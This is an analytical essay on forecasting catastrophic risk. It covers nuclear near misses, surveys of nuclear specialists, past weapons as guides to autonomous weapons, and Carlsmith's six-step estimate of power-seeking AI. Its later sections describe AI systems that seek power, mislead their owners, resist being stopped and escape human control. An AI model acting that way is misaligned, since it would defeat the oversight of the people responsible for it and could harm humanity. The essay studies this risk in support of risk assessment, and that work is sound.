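Counting near misses adds data to the nuclear record. Researchers have listed 60 incidents since 1945 that may have risked nuclear war, including false alarms and international crises. A near-miss model estimates the rate of nuclear war by multiplying the frequency of such incidents by the chance that a given incident escalates.

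Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler built such a model in 2013 for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. In an inadvertent war, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. This differs from an accidental detonation, which happens without orders from leaders, and from a deliberate attack, in which leaders understand the situation correctly. The model combines the rate of false alarms, the probability of a crisis and the probability that leaders respond to an alarm by launching.

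Invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches leaders once every ten years. The two countries are in crisis 5% of the time, and their leaders would launch on 10% of alarms during a crisis but on only 0.1% at other times. The yearly risk is

0.1 × (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.06%.

About five-sixths of that risk comes from the 5% of the time when the countries are in crisis, so preventing crises, or giving leaders more time to decide during one, would reduce the risk more than an equal improvement in calm periods.

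Counting incidents adds little to a forecast unless someone can also judge from the details how close each one came to nuclear war. If each of the 60 incidents had a 5% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be only 4.6%, so the average chance was probably below 5%. The rule of succession, applied to 60 incidents without a war, gives a chance of 1/62 for the next one. With 60 incidents in about 70 years, that makes the yearly risk about 1.4%. Applying the rule directly to 70 years without a nuclear war gives 1/72, which is also about 1.4%.

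Such judgments vary widely. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in a hundred. Spread over 81 years, Kennedy's lower figure adds 0.41 percentage points to the average yearly risk, and Bundy's adds 0.012. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the officials who advised on the crisis, in which the hawks favoured whatever was most likely to force the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves put avoiding nuclear war first. Officials who disagreed that much about what to do may also remember the danger differently.

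Hellman, a cryptographer who has applied engineers' methods of risk assessment to nuclear deterrence, explains why crises are so hard to grade. Engineers can count the failures of a cooling pump in a power station because the pump either works or has failed. Crises come in every degree of seriousness, and it is often unclear which of two was more dangerous. He argues that an estimate within a factor of ten or even a hundred can still be useful, which is true for some decisions. A government could use very crude evidence to tell a failure rate of 1 in 100 million a year from one of 1 in 100, but not to choose between 0.1% and 1%.

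### What survival proves

A further objection is that if nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be alive now to count the years without one. On this view, a long peace is weak evidence of safety, because any surviving observer would see one however dangerous the world had been. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

The more people a war would have killed, the stronger the effect could be. Suppose many worlds each had a 50% chance of a nuclear war. If the war killed a tenth of the population, 53% of the people still alive across all these worlds would have seen no war. That is close to the true 50%, so their records would be only slightly misleading. If the war killed 99%, then 99% of those still alive would have seen no war, and their worlds would look safe even though the risk had been 50%. The objection is therefore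 weak against applying the rule of succession to a single nuclear attack, which nearly everyone would survive, and strongest against applying it to extinction.

Even for a war that would have killed the observer, the argument that people can learn nothing about the risk from their own survival may have implausible consequences. A family in Washington would probably have died in any large Soviet attack, while a family in rural New Zealand would probably have lived. If the Washington family can learn nothing from its survival, the two families should estimate different risks for the same war from the same history, even though they could telephone each other and compare notes. In another well-known reply, the philosopher John Leslie argued that a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered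 about it if they had killed him.

Smaller disasters provide evidence about the risk even if the philosophical question remains unsettled. If the world had been very dangerous and humanity had survived by luck, the record since 1945 should contain some nuclear attacks that stopped after one or two weapons, but it contains none. Grilo argues similarly about war in general. Conflicts that killed 5% or 20% of humanity would have left plenty of people to record them, and no year in his data, which start in 1816, came near those levels. This evidence is weaker for a weapon that would either fail or kill everyone, since it would leave no smaller disasters to count.

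### The 2024 survey of nuclear specialists

Forecasters can use judgment to consider evidence that counts of past events leave out, such as relations between Russia and NATO. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. The specialists needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045.

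The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A separate group of 401 members of the public gave 10%. The middle half of the specialists' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. Older surveys of specialists asked about different events, and their medians also vary widely.

The specialists' 5% is close to the 4.7% from the rule of succession only because that calculation assumes a one-in-four chance of escalation. Assuming one in nineteen would give the superforecasters' estimate instead. People who gave low forecasts cited the long absence of nuclear attacks, deterrence through mutual destruction, and the number of cities that would have to burn before ten million people died. People who gave high forecasts cited current conflicts, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control.

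Williams and colleagues then asked how likely various events were by 2030 and how each would change the forecast for 2045. The multipliers in this table apply to a person's own forecast of catastrophe.

| Event before 2030 | Specialists: chance | Specialists: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1.0% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
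| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| More than 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| More than 500 deaths in fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

How useful an event is to watch depends on its probability as well as its multiplier. For someone who shares the specialists' medians, an invasion of Taiwan would raise the forecast from 5% to 11.5%. The forecasts with and without an invasion, weighted by probability, must average 5%, so the forecast without one must be about 2.8%. Reaching 2030 without a deliberate detonation would lower the same person's forecast only from 5% to about 4.8%, because they already thought one very unlikely. The Taiwan multiplier is less reliable than the others because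 only 36 specialists supplied it.

Like other conditional forecasts, the multipliers describe what people would infer from an event, which may differ from what the event would cause. About half the specialists would raise their forecast after an accidental detonation, but roughly 15% of all participants would lower theirs, reasoning that the shock could push governments to make their weapons safer.

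These answers provide a rough check on the assumed chance of escalation. A fourfold rise takes the specialists' 5% to 20%, not far from one in four, while a 6.7-fold rise takes the superforecasters' 1% to about 7%. The specialists' medians for deliberate and inadvertent detonations by 2030 add up to 2.3%. The rule of succession, applied in spring 2024, would have given 6.7% for the same period, or 3.4% with the Jeffreys prior. If the specialists are right about both the detonations and the multipliers, attacks by 2030 account for only about 0.4 of their 5 percentage points. The rest must come from attacks between 2030 and 2045. At a 20% chance of escalation, the yearly risk of an attack in that period would have to be about four times as high as before 2030.

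Some specialists may expect that. The pattern could also arise because medians for different questions come from different people, or because people find it hard to keep small probabilities consistent. There is direct evidence of the last problem, since the researchers discarded at least one answer from 50 of the 151 participants for contradicting their other answers or their written reasons. The discarded answers were fewer than 5% of all the forecasts, and the questions were demanding, with a median of nine hours' work. Superforecasters deserve some extra weight for their record, but Williams and colleagues concede that most of the evidence for such skill comes from questions that closed within one to six months. That evidence is of little help in judging whether 1% is a better forecast than 5% over two decades.

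In a second round, participants estimated how much policies would reduce the risk, and this time they were told to count only what a policy would cause. Under one proposal, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and would suspend high-risk uses. The median specialist thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. Specialists gave the proposal a 20% chance of adoption, and superforecasters 9%. Both groups expected a larger reduction in risk from a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, with estimates of 25% from specialists and 15% from superforecasters.

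Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) summarises an October 2025 seminar at which Alexander Sorg presented an article version of the research. The medians are still 5% and 1%, so the article should not count as a second survey that confirms the first. It gives more prominence to the finding that participants saw relatively little benefit in a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, or in ending the US president's sole authority to launch them. That finding runs against much of the public debate.

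## What earlier weapons suggest about autonomous weapons and AI

Forecasters have no AI catastrophes to count, so they use the records of technologies they think AI resembles, and their forecasts depend heavily on which technologies they choose.

If AI belongs with new weapons, the rule of succession gives it a 1/8 chance, or 12.5%, of killing a tenth of humanity, because none of the six weapons in the table below has done so. If AI is instead a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, the chance falls to 1/26, or 3.8%. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 such technologies, none of which killed a tenth of humanity within five years. Some people who fear AI compare it to a more capable species arriving among less capable ones. If, to use invented numbers, three of ten such arrivals had wiped out the less capable species, the rule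 would give 4/12, or 33%.

Under the Jeffreys prior, the first two figures drop by nearly half, to 7.1% and 2%, so they depend more on the prior than on history. The record of earlier weapons is more useful for narrower questions, such as how quickly armies adopt a new weapon, whether treaties limit it, and how well people at the time foresaw its effects.

### Six weapons compared

| Weapon | From invention to mass use | Deaths | Restraint or ban | Notable accident or error |
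|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns | Gatling gun, 1862, to the First World War, 1914: 52 years | No separate count; a large share of the war's roughly nine million dead soldiers | None | None on a large scale |
| Poison gas | German chlorine project, late 1914, to Ypres, April 1915: months | About 90,000 in the First World War | Treaties of 1925 (use) and 1993 (possession) | Mustard gas from a bombed American ship killed at least 83 people at Bari, Italy, in 1943 |
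| Strategic bombing | First bomb from an aeroplane, 1911, to 1940: 29 years | Around a million civilians in the Second World War | Rules on targets, but no ban on bombers | American bombs killed more than 100 American soldiers in Normandy in July 1944 |
| Nuclear weapons | Discovery of fission, 1938, to 1945: under 7 years | At least 214,000 | A 1968 treaty limits their spread; no nuclear-armed state accepts a ban | Fallout from a 1954 US test poisoned islanders and a Japanese fishing crew |
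| Biological weapons | Japanese programme, early 1930s, to attacks in China around 1940: under 10 years | Disputed: tens to hundreds of thousands | Treaties of 1925 (use) and 1972 (possession), which the Soviet Union secretly broke | An anthrax leak killed at least 66 people at Sverdlovsk in 1979 |
| Armed drones | First US strikes, 2001, to Ukraine, 2022: 21 years | Probably tens of thousands or more | No specific treaty | A mistaken US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 |

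The nuclear death toll comes from *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke. Historians' estimates for the other weapons are rougher, and those for biological weapons and drones are little better than order-of-magnitude guesses. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with a global catastrophe, because even if machine guns had killed every soldier who died in the First World War, the toll would have been about 0.5% of the people then alive.

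A weapon's usefulness affected its death toll more than how quickly armies adopted it. Gas went from project to battlefield in months and killed about 90,000 people, while machine guns took half a century and killed far more. Usefulness also explains which weapons were banned by treaty. Gas drifted with the wind and lost much of its effect once soldiers had masks, and germs were slow and hard to aim, so governments could give up both without losing much military strength. Machine guns and bombers won battles, and no treaty bans either.

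Autonomous weapons resemble machine guns more than gas, since an army can aim them and they save its own soldiers. On Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), 48 forecasters in 2025 put the chance of a signature before 2031 at 5%. A ban is still possible. Maas and colleagues point out that states and campaigners have limited blinding lasers, radiological weapons and the military use of environmental change to a degree few had thought possible a few years earlier.

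### What people predicted at the time

Armies grew after Richard Gatling invented his gun, although he had hoped it would make them smaller. He reasoned that if one soldier could do the work of a hundred, fewer men would have to serve, and fewer would die of wounds and disease.

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw financier, did much better. In six volumes published in 1898, he argued that modern rifles and artillery would force soldiers into trenches, make attacks across open ground ruinous and turn a great war into a long siege ending in bankruptcy, hunger and revolution. The First World War followed that description closely, including the revolutions in Russia and Germany. But Bloch also concluded that such a war had become impossible, except as a form of suicide, which was wrong if read as a forecast that no great power would start one.

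British officials made the opposite error before the Second World War. They assumed in 1937 that Germany would bomb Britain for 60 days, killing 600,000 people and injuring 1.2 million. According to Richard Titmuss's official history, bombing and missiles killed about 60,600 civilians in Britain during the whole war. The forecast implied 10,000 deaths a day, but the average during the main bombing campaign, from September 1940 to May 1941, was about 175.

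The officials had multiplied the expected tonnage of bombs by 50 casualties a ton, a ratio based on a few raids in the First World War. Those raids had caught people without shelters or much warning. By 1940 the government had distributed shelters and evacuated about 1.5 million people, partly because it believed the forecast. These precautions saved lives, but they explain only part of the tenfold error. Many historians think exaggerated fear of bombing also made British ministers more willing to give way to Hitler in 1938.

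Physicists used no past cases when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse and burn across the planet. Fusion would have to release energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe and other physicists worked out that the air would lose energy faster, so the reaction would stop. They were satisfied of this before the first test in July 1945, although the best-known written version, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946. Those three reached the same conclusion but called for further work, because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor. Enrico Fermi reportedly offered colleagues a bet on the outcome just before the 1945 test.

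The physicists were right, but a later calculation from the same weapons programme was badly wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Toby Ord sets the two cases side by side as evidence about how far to trust such work. The risk of a catastrophe that a calculation rules out is at least

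chance that the calculation is wrong × chance of catastrophe if it is wrong.

If one such calculation in a hundred contains a serious error, and catastrophe would follow in one in a thousand of those cases, the risk is at least 1 in 100,000, however small the calculated figure. The same limit applies to claimed proofs that an AI system is safe.

C. P. Snow, a novelist and former scientific administrator, made the strongest prediction in his 1960 address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said that if the arms race continued, China and several other states would have nuclear weapons within six years, and some of those bombs would explode within ten, through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty. China tested its first bomb in 1964, within his six years, but no nuclear bomb exploded in war or by accident in the ten years after the address. The arms race did continue,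 and both superpowers had more warheads in 1970 than in 1960, though Snow's defenders could say that the treaties of 1963 and 1968 slowed it.

### The surveys of 1997, 2005 and 2015

Later surveys asked groups of specialists for probabilities instead of certainties.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons | A nuclear weapon strikes a military or civilian target | Averages of 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 | The first two periods passed without an attack; the third runs to 2047 |
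| 2005 | 79 security specialists | A nuclear attack anywhere | Medians of 10% within 5 years, 20% within 10 | No attack in either period |
| 2015 | 50 security specialists | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 6.8% within 20 or 25 years | Still open |

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the 1997 answers. Participants used a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so someone who believed the risk was 4% had to answer 0% or 10%. An average of about 5% could therefore come from six people who said 0% and five who said 10%. Williams and colleagues call the 29% a median, but Tetlock and colleagues report it as an average.

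The survey's average forecasts were 11% by 2022 and 29% by 2047. Since the event had not happened by 2022, they imply a chance of (0.29 - 0.11) / (1 - 0.11), or 20%, for 2022 to 2047, which is the figure to quote today. The implied yearly risk also roughly doubles, from 0.43% between 2007 and 2022 to 0.90% between 2022 and 2047, then falls to 0.34% after 2047. The specialists may have had a reason to expect a dangerous quarter-century, but they more likely gave quick answers on a coarse scale.

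Another 23 participants, who were not specialists, gave higher averages of 13% and 18% for the first two periods. No attack came, so the specialists scored better, but when a single event does not happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability always scores best. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for an imaginary world in which nuclear war broke out before 2007, and the specialists did worse than the others. In the same data, forecasters who believed nuclear deterrence is robust tended to be more accurate, but this finding has the same weakness.

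Senator Richard Lugar published the 2005 survey as *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*. The averages were well above the medians, at 16.4% for five years and 29% for ten, according to the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005). A few high answers can pull up an average. A statistical review, Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), found an unusually large number of answers between 50% and 59%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. Johns Hopkins APL also quotes a 2005 paper that misreported the survey's 29.2% as the chance of an attack on the United States, when the survey had asked about an attack anywhere in the world. The 29% from 1997 is an unrelated figure that covered fifty years.

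Four years after the survey, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, remarked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. This is wrong for the nuclear question, because a 10% forecast means that five years without an attack are nine times as likely as an attack. Ten years without an attack don't refute the ten-year forecast of 20% either. They had an 80% chance under that forecast and a 99% chance under a rival forecast of 1%, so someone who had found the two equally credible should move only to 55% in favour of the rival. The survey's estimates were probably too high, but the absence of an attack is weak evidence of that.

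A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, which is why events refuted Snow's forecast but not Lugar's. Repeated forecasts are much easier to test. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the following year at 20%, perhaps 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) replied that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years and suggested that the true figure was about ten times lower. If the risk had stayed at 20% a year, the chance of no explosion between 2007 and 2026 would have been 1.4%. At 2% a year, it would have been 68%. The absence of an explosion therefore favours the lower figure by 47 to 1. Garwin's forecast covered only the next year, so this is evidence against a constant 20% risk and not strictly against what he said.

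The survey by the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21, 2015) is also hard to score, because sources disagree about the period it covers. PS21's announcement gives the period as 20 years in one place and 25 in another, while Williams and colleagues list the deadline as 2030 in a table. They also give a median of 5%, so the 6.8% figure is probably the average.

PS21 also asked about particular conflicts, and those answers are more informative. The specialists thought India and Pakistan were the most likely pair of states to fight, at 40%, with a 9% chance of a nuclear exchange. A conflict between Iran and the United States, Israel or the Gulf states came next, at 27%, with a 6% chance of nuclear use. The ranking did well, since both conflicts happened in 2025. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June. Nobody used nuclear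 weapons in either conflict. The specialists had implied that about one in five such conflicts would involve nuclear weapons, and at that rate the chance of seeing two without nuclear use is about 60%, so these conflicts barely test their estimate of escalation.

Some forecasts are never tested because people act on them. In 2022, American intelligence officials estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded its troops near Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment describes a diplomatic campaign, apparently begun after the assessment, to warn Moscow. Russia then withdrew its troops across the river before they could be surrounded, so nobody will know whether 50% was too high.

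### The record of autonomous weapons

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons concern weapons that choose their own targets once activated, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. Older weapons already fit much of that description. Maas and colleagues trace such weapons back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War and note that dozens of countries protect their ships with guns that can shoot down missiles automatically. A 2017 survey they cite found 49 deployed systems that could choose and attack targets without an operator.

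The clearest cases of such weapons killing people by mistake involve a defensive system, the American Patriot missile battery, which killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both men on board. On 2 April a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the crews had worked largely automatically and had been trained to trust the software. It also found that with about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, the radars had so many chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft that even a very rare error was likely to kill someone, and the same reasoning applies to any similar weapon.

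The Libyan case is much less certain. In 2021 a UN panel reported that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating soldiers the year before. The panel said that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone by itself. Maas and colleagues nevertheless summarise the report as suggesting that the Kargu-2 had been used fully autonomously, and many newspapers announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 attacks people without an operator's decision.

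The war in Ukraine has involved far more drones, and some control over them has gradually shifted from operators to software. Many drones now follow a target on their own after an operator has picked it, so they can finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the UN description, these are not autonomous weapons, because a person selected the target. They would be if the operator marked an area and left the drone to find a target in it, a change that might need only new software. "We strive for full autonomy," Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, said in June 2025. Developers had demonstrated basic versions by then. Analysts writing in early 2026 still described fully autonomous forces as a funded and actively pursued goal rather than the way the war was being fought.

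Israel used a swarm of drones in Gaza in May 2021 to find, identify and strike targets, according to Maas and colleagues. In its later war there, it relied on software that recommends targets to human officers. SIPRI reports that some states and experts want the UN talks to cover such software too, because an officer who approves a list within seconds may add little judgment of their own. Forecasters have trouble counting autonomous attacks because wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved them, so the true number of autonomous killings could already be well above the number anyone can prove.

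### How autonomous weapons could cause mass harm

The first route is to launch cheap weapons in large numbers. A rifle or a piloted drone needs a person to operate it, but one person could launch any number of weapons that choose their own targets. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whom Maas and colleagues cite, imagined small drones that cost $100 each and kill one person half the time. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million, and he doubled that to $40 million to cover delivery.

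That is not cheap by the standards of other weapons, since estimates for a single North Korean nuclear warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. By the same arithmetic, a global catastrophe with 830 million deaths would require 1.66 billion drones, costing $332 billion. According to one forecast, the world will buy 9.6 million consumer drones in 2030. At that rate, buying 1.66 billion would take more than 170 years. Maas and colleagues use a threshold of one million deaths, which would require only two million drones. They judged even that unlikely in the near term, partly because the defence publisher Jane's had expected the world to buy only 2,000 attack drones in the decade after 2019.

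Production has since overtaken that forecast. Ukraine alone reported making more than two million drones in 2024, though most were small, cheap models that Jane's probably did not count. Supply now looks like much less of a limit, at least for a million deaths. The assumed success rate also looks less plausible. If half of two million drones had each killed someone, a million people would have died in a year, whereas all the weapons in the war have killed hundreds of thousands in more than four years. Soldiers protect themselves by jamming drones, shooting at them, hanging nets and hiding. Aguirre's 50% resembles the British figure of 50 casualties a ton, since both describe an attack on people who haven't yet learned to protect themselves. A surprise attack on a city might still come close to Aguirre's rate.

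Unintended escalation needs far fewer weapons. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how autonomous aircraft or submarines from rival states could react to each other until one fires, or how an automatic reply to a cyberattack could start a conflict that no leader chose. There is a precedent in financial markets, where automated trading helped to drive the main American share index down by about 9% within minutes on 6 May 2010 before it recovered. Exchanges can suspend trading and cancel sales, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Identical software adds to the danger, because every weapon running it has the same flaws and many could make the same mistake on the same day.

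*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also warns of weaker human oversight and poor reliability in unfamiliar settings. Wars are full of unfamiliar settings, and an enemy has reason to create more.

Autonomous weapons could also make wars easier to start. Leaders hesitate partly because their own soldiers will die, and using machines would reduce those deaths. Bear Braumoeller estimated that each war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War. If autonomous weapons doubled the rate of wars between states from one every two years to one a year, the risk of a war that deadly by 2045 would rise from 4.7% to 9.1%. That is an upper limit for this mechanism, because the additional wars would mostly be small ones that leaders had previously thought not worth the lives. AI could also have the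 opposite effect. A RAND study of July 2025 concluded that it may on balance strengthen international stability.

In *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) asked 30 experts to score the direction and strength of the effects that twelve military technologies would have up to 2040. On average, the experts expected AI in weapons to worsen arms races, make crises more dangerous and weaken humanitarian principles. They expected AI for intelligence and command to make crises safer, because leaders would see more clearly what the other side was doing. The experts answered before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and their scores can't be turned into a probability of war.

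Public forecasts mostly cover nearer events. In 2025 Metaculus asked when a member of the G-20, a group of large economies, would first deploy lethal AI weapons that need no human decision. The median answer from 17 forecasters was May 2031. The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to July 2037, with a 7.4% chance of a date after January 2050. Warships in several G-20 countries already carry guns that fire without a human decision, so the forecasters must have had more advanced weapons in mind, and part of the spread may come from different ideas of what would count. Separately, 59 Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that "slaughterbots", small drones that hunt people, will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. A global catastrophe from such drones could still be very unlikely, because it would require more than ten million times as many deaths.

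### How far the analogy holds

History supports some scepticism about feared weapons. Bombing killed a tenth as many people in Britain as officials expected, and gas never destroyed the cities that writers of the 1930s said it would. Low cost did not lead to mass use either. A 1969 UN study, which Maas and colleagues quote while warning that it is outdated, estimated the cost of causing civilian casualties over a given area at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Three years later, governments agreed to ban biological weapons. People also adapted, with masks, shelters, warning systems, treaties and locks on warheads.

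A weapon can be extremely dangerous without having killed many people yet, so the low death tolls are weaker evidence than they seem. The American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people. If there had been a 10% chance that leaders would carry it out, the expected toll would have been 28.5 million, but there would still have been a 90% chance of seeing the same death tolls in the table above. Britain's experience in 1940 did not test the forecasts for nuclear war either. The claim that feared weapons kill fewer people than predicted is well supported for weapons that armies have used on a large scale, but there is almost no evidence that it holds for nuclear weapons, the one kind that could cause a global catastrophe.

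Adapting to a new weapon also takes time, and enough people have to survive to do it. Soldiers had crude gas masks within weeks of the first chlorine attack because it had killed only a small part of the army. Autonomous weapons are prompting the same process in Ukraine, where people have developed a new defence against each new drone. A disaster that destroyed the institutions responsible for learning from it would leave no chance to adapt.

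Weapons have a more basic flaw as a reference class for AI more broadly, because a bomb does not choose aims, copy itself, mislead its owners or help to design a better bomb. If soldiers stop supplying a machine gun, it stops killing. The people most worried about AI fear a system that would resist being stopped, and none of the six weapons offers evidence about how such resistance would end. Biological weapons come closest, since germs reproduce and evolve, but germs do not plan. The weapons record is therefore a poor guide to this danger, though showing that the danger is large would take a separate argument.

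Restricting the class to weapons also leaves out unintended harm. In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished two decades earlier reappeared, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and by one estimate killed about 700,000 people, more than three times the toll of the atomic bombs. The three-masted sailing ship, one of Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 24 technologies, carried Europeans and their diseases to the Americas. About 56 million people there, roughly a tenth of humanity, had died by 1600, according to a 2019 study by Alexander Koch and colleagues. Those deaths took a century, so they don't meet the five-year limit for a global catastrophe, but a forecaster who counted them anyway would get 2/26, or 7.7%, instead of 3.8%.

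Earlier weapons are the right reference class for autonomous drones under human command. Their history supports a forecast of wide use, weak treaties, fatal errors and death tolls far below a tenth of humanity, unless the drones help to start a nuclear war. For AI that might act on aims of its own, a forecaster has to give a weight to each possible reference class. For example, they might give 70% to weapons, with an implied risk of 1%, and 30% to another class, with an implied risk of 20%. The combined forecast is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. Six of those 6.7 percentage points come from the class they think less likely to be right, so further research on the history of weapons would hardly change their forecast.

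## Breaking the risk into steps and scenarios

A forecaster can describe how a catastrophe would come about and estimate each step separately, instead of choosing a reference class. Engineers do this for accidents that are too rare for their frequency to be estimated from past cases. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), the first large example was a 1975 study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study split a reactor disaster into smaller failures that engineers could observe, and combined their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that the method assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for AI systems that handle open-ended tasks. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe also lack failure records for most steps, so they estimate those steps by judgment.

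If a catastrophe requires A, B and C to happen in turn, its probability is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar means "given". The conditions matter. Suppose a warehouse has a 2% chance of a fire each year, and its sprinklers fail in 5% of tests. Multiplying gives a 0.1% chance of a fire that the sprinklers don't put out. But if half of all fires cut the power to the sprinkler pump, the chance of failure given a fire is at least 50%, and the answer is at least 1%.

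### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of this kind for AI has six steps. Carlsmith (2021) used it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that AI systems will seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help those plans. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

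| Step, by 2070 | Chance if all earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
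| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He gave the third step only 40% partly because he thought that developers might be able to train away most visible power-seeking and that testing would reveal many problems before release. At the fourth step, he expected smaller incidents to serve as warnings but doubted that every company and government would respond well. The fifth step is a large jump from the fourth, which requires only $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

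Small changes in the steps compound. Raising every step by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7%.

Lowering the probability of every step by ten points gives a total of 1.6%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 40% over 50% for a given step, yet raising all six by ten points multiplies the total by about 2.5, and lowering them all by ten divides it by about 3.2. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, but a ten-point rise at every step would be enough to produce it. A reader who now considers the first step certain can divide the original 5.1% by 0.65, which raises it to 7.9%.

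The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that skip a step, for example if someone builds an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He left out catastrophes in which AI does what its users want, such as a war fought with autonomous weapons. If those had a 4% chance and were independent of the first route, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 - (0.95 × 0.96), or 8.8%.

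### Whether long chains push the answer down

Some critics think that splitting a risk into many steps almost guarantees a low estimate, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Many people hesitate to go above 90% for any claim about the future. If ten steps each deserve 99%, the true product is 90%, but a cautious forecaster who writes 90% each time gets 35%. People may also forget that the estimate for each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. In a world where AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, controlling them has turned out to be hard and the warnings haven't worked. Someone who pictures today's world when estimating the next step will probably give it too low a probability.

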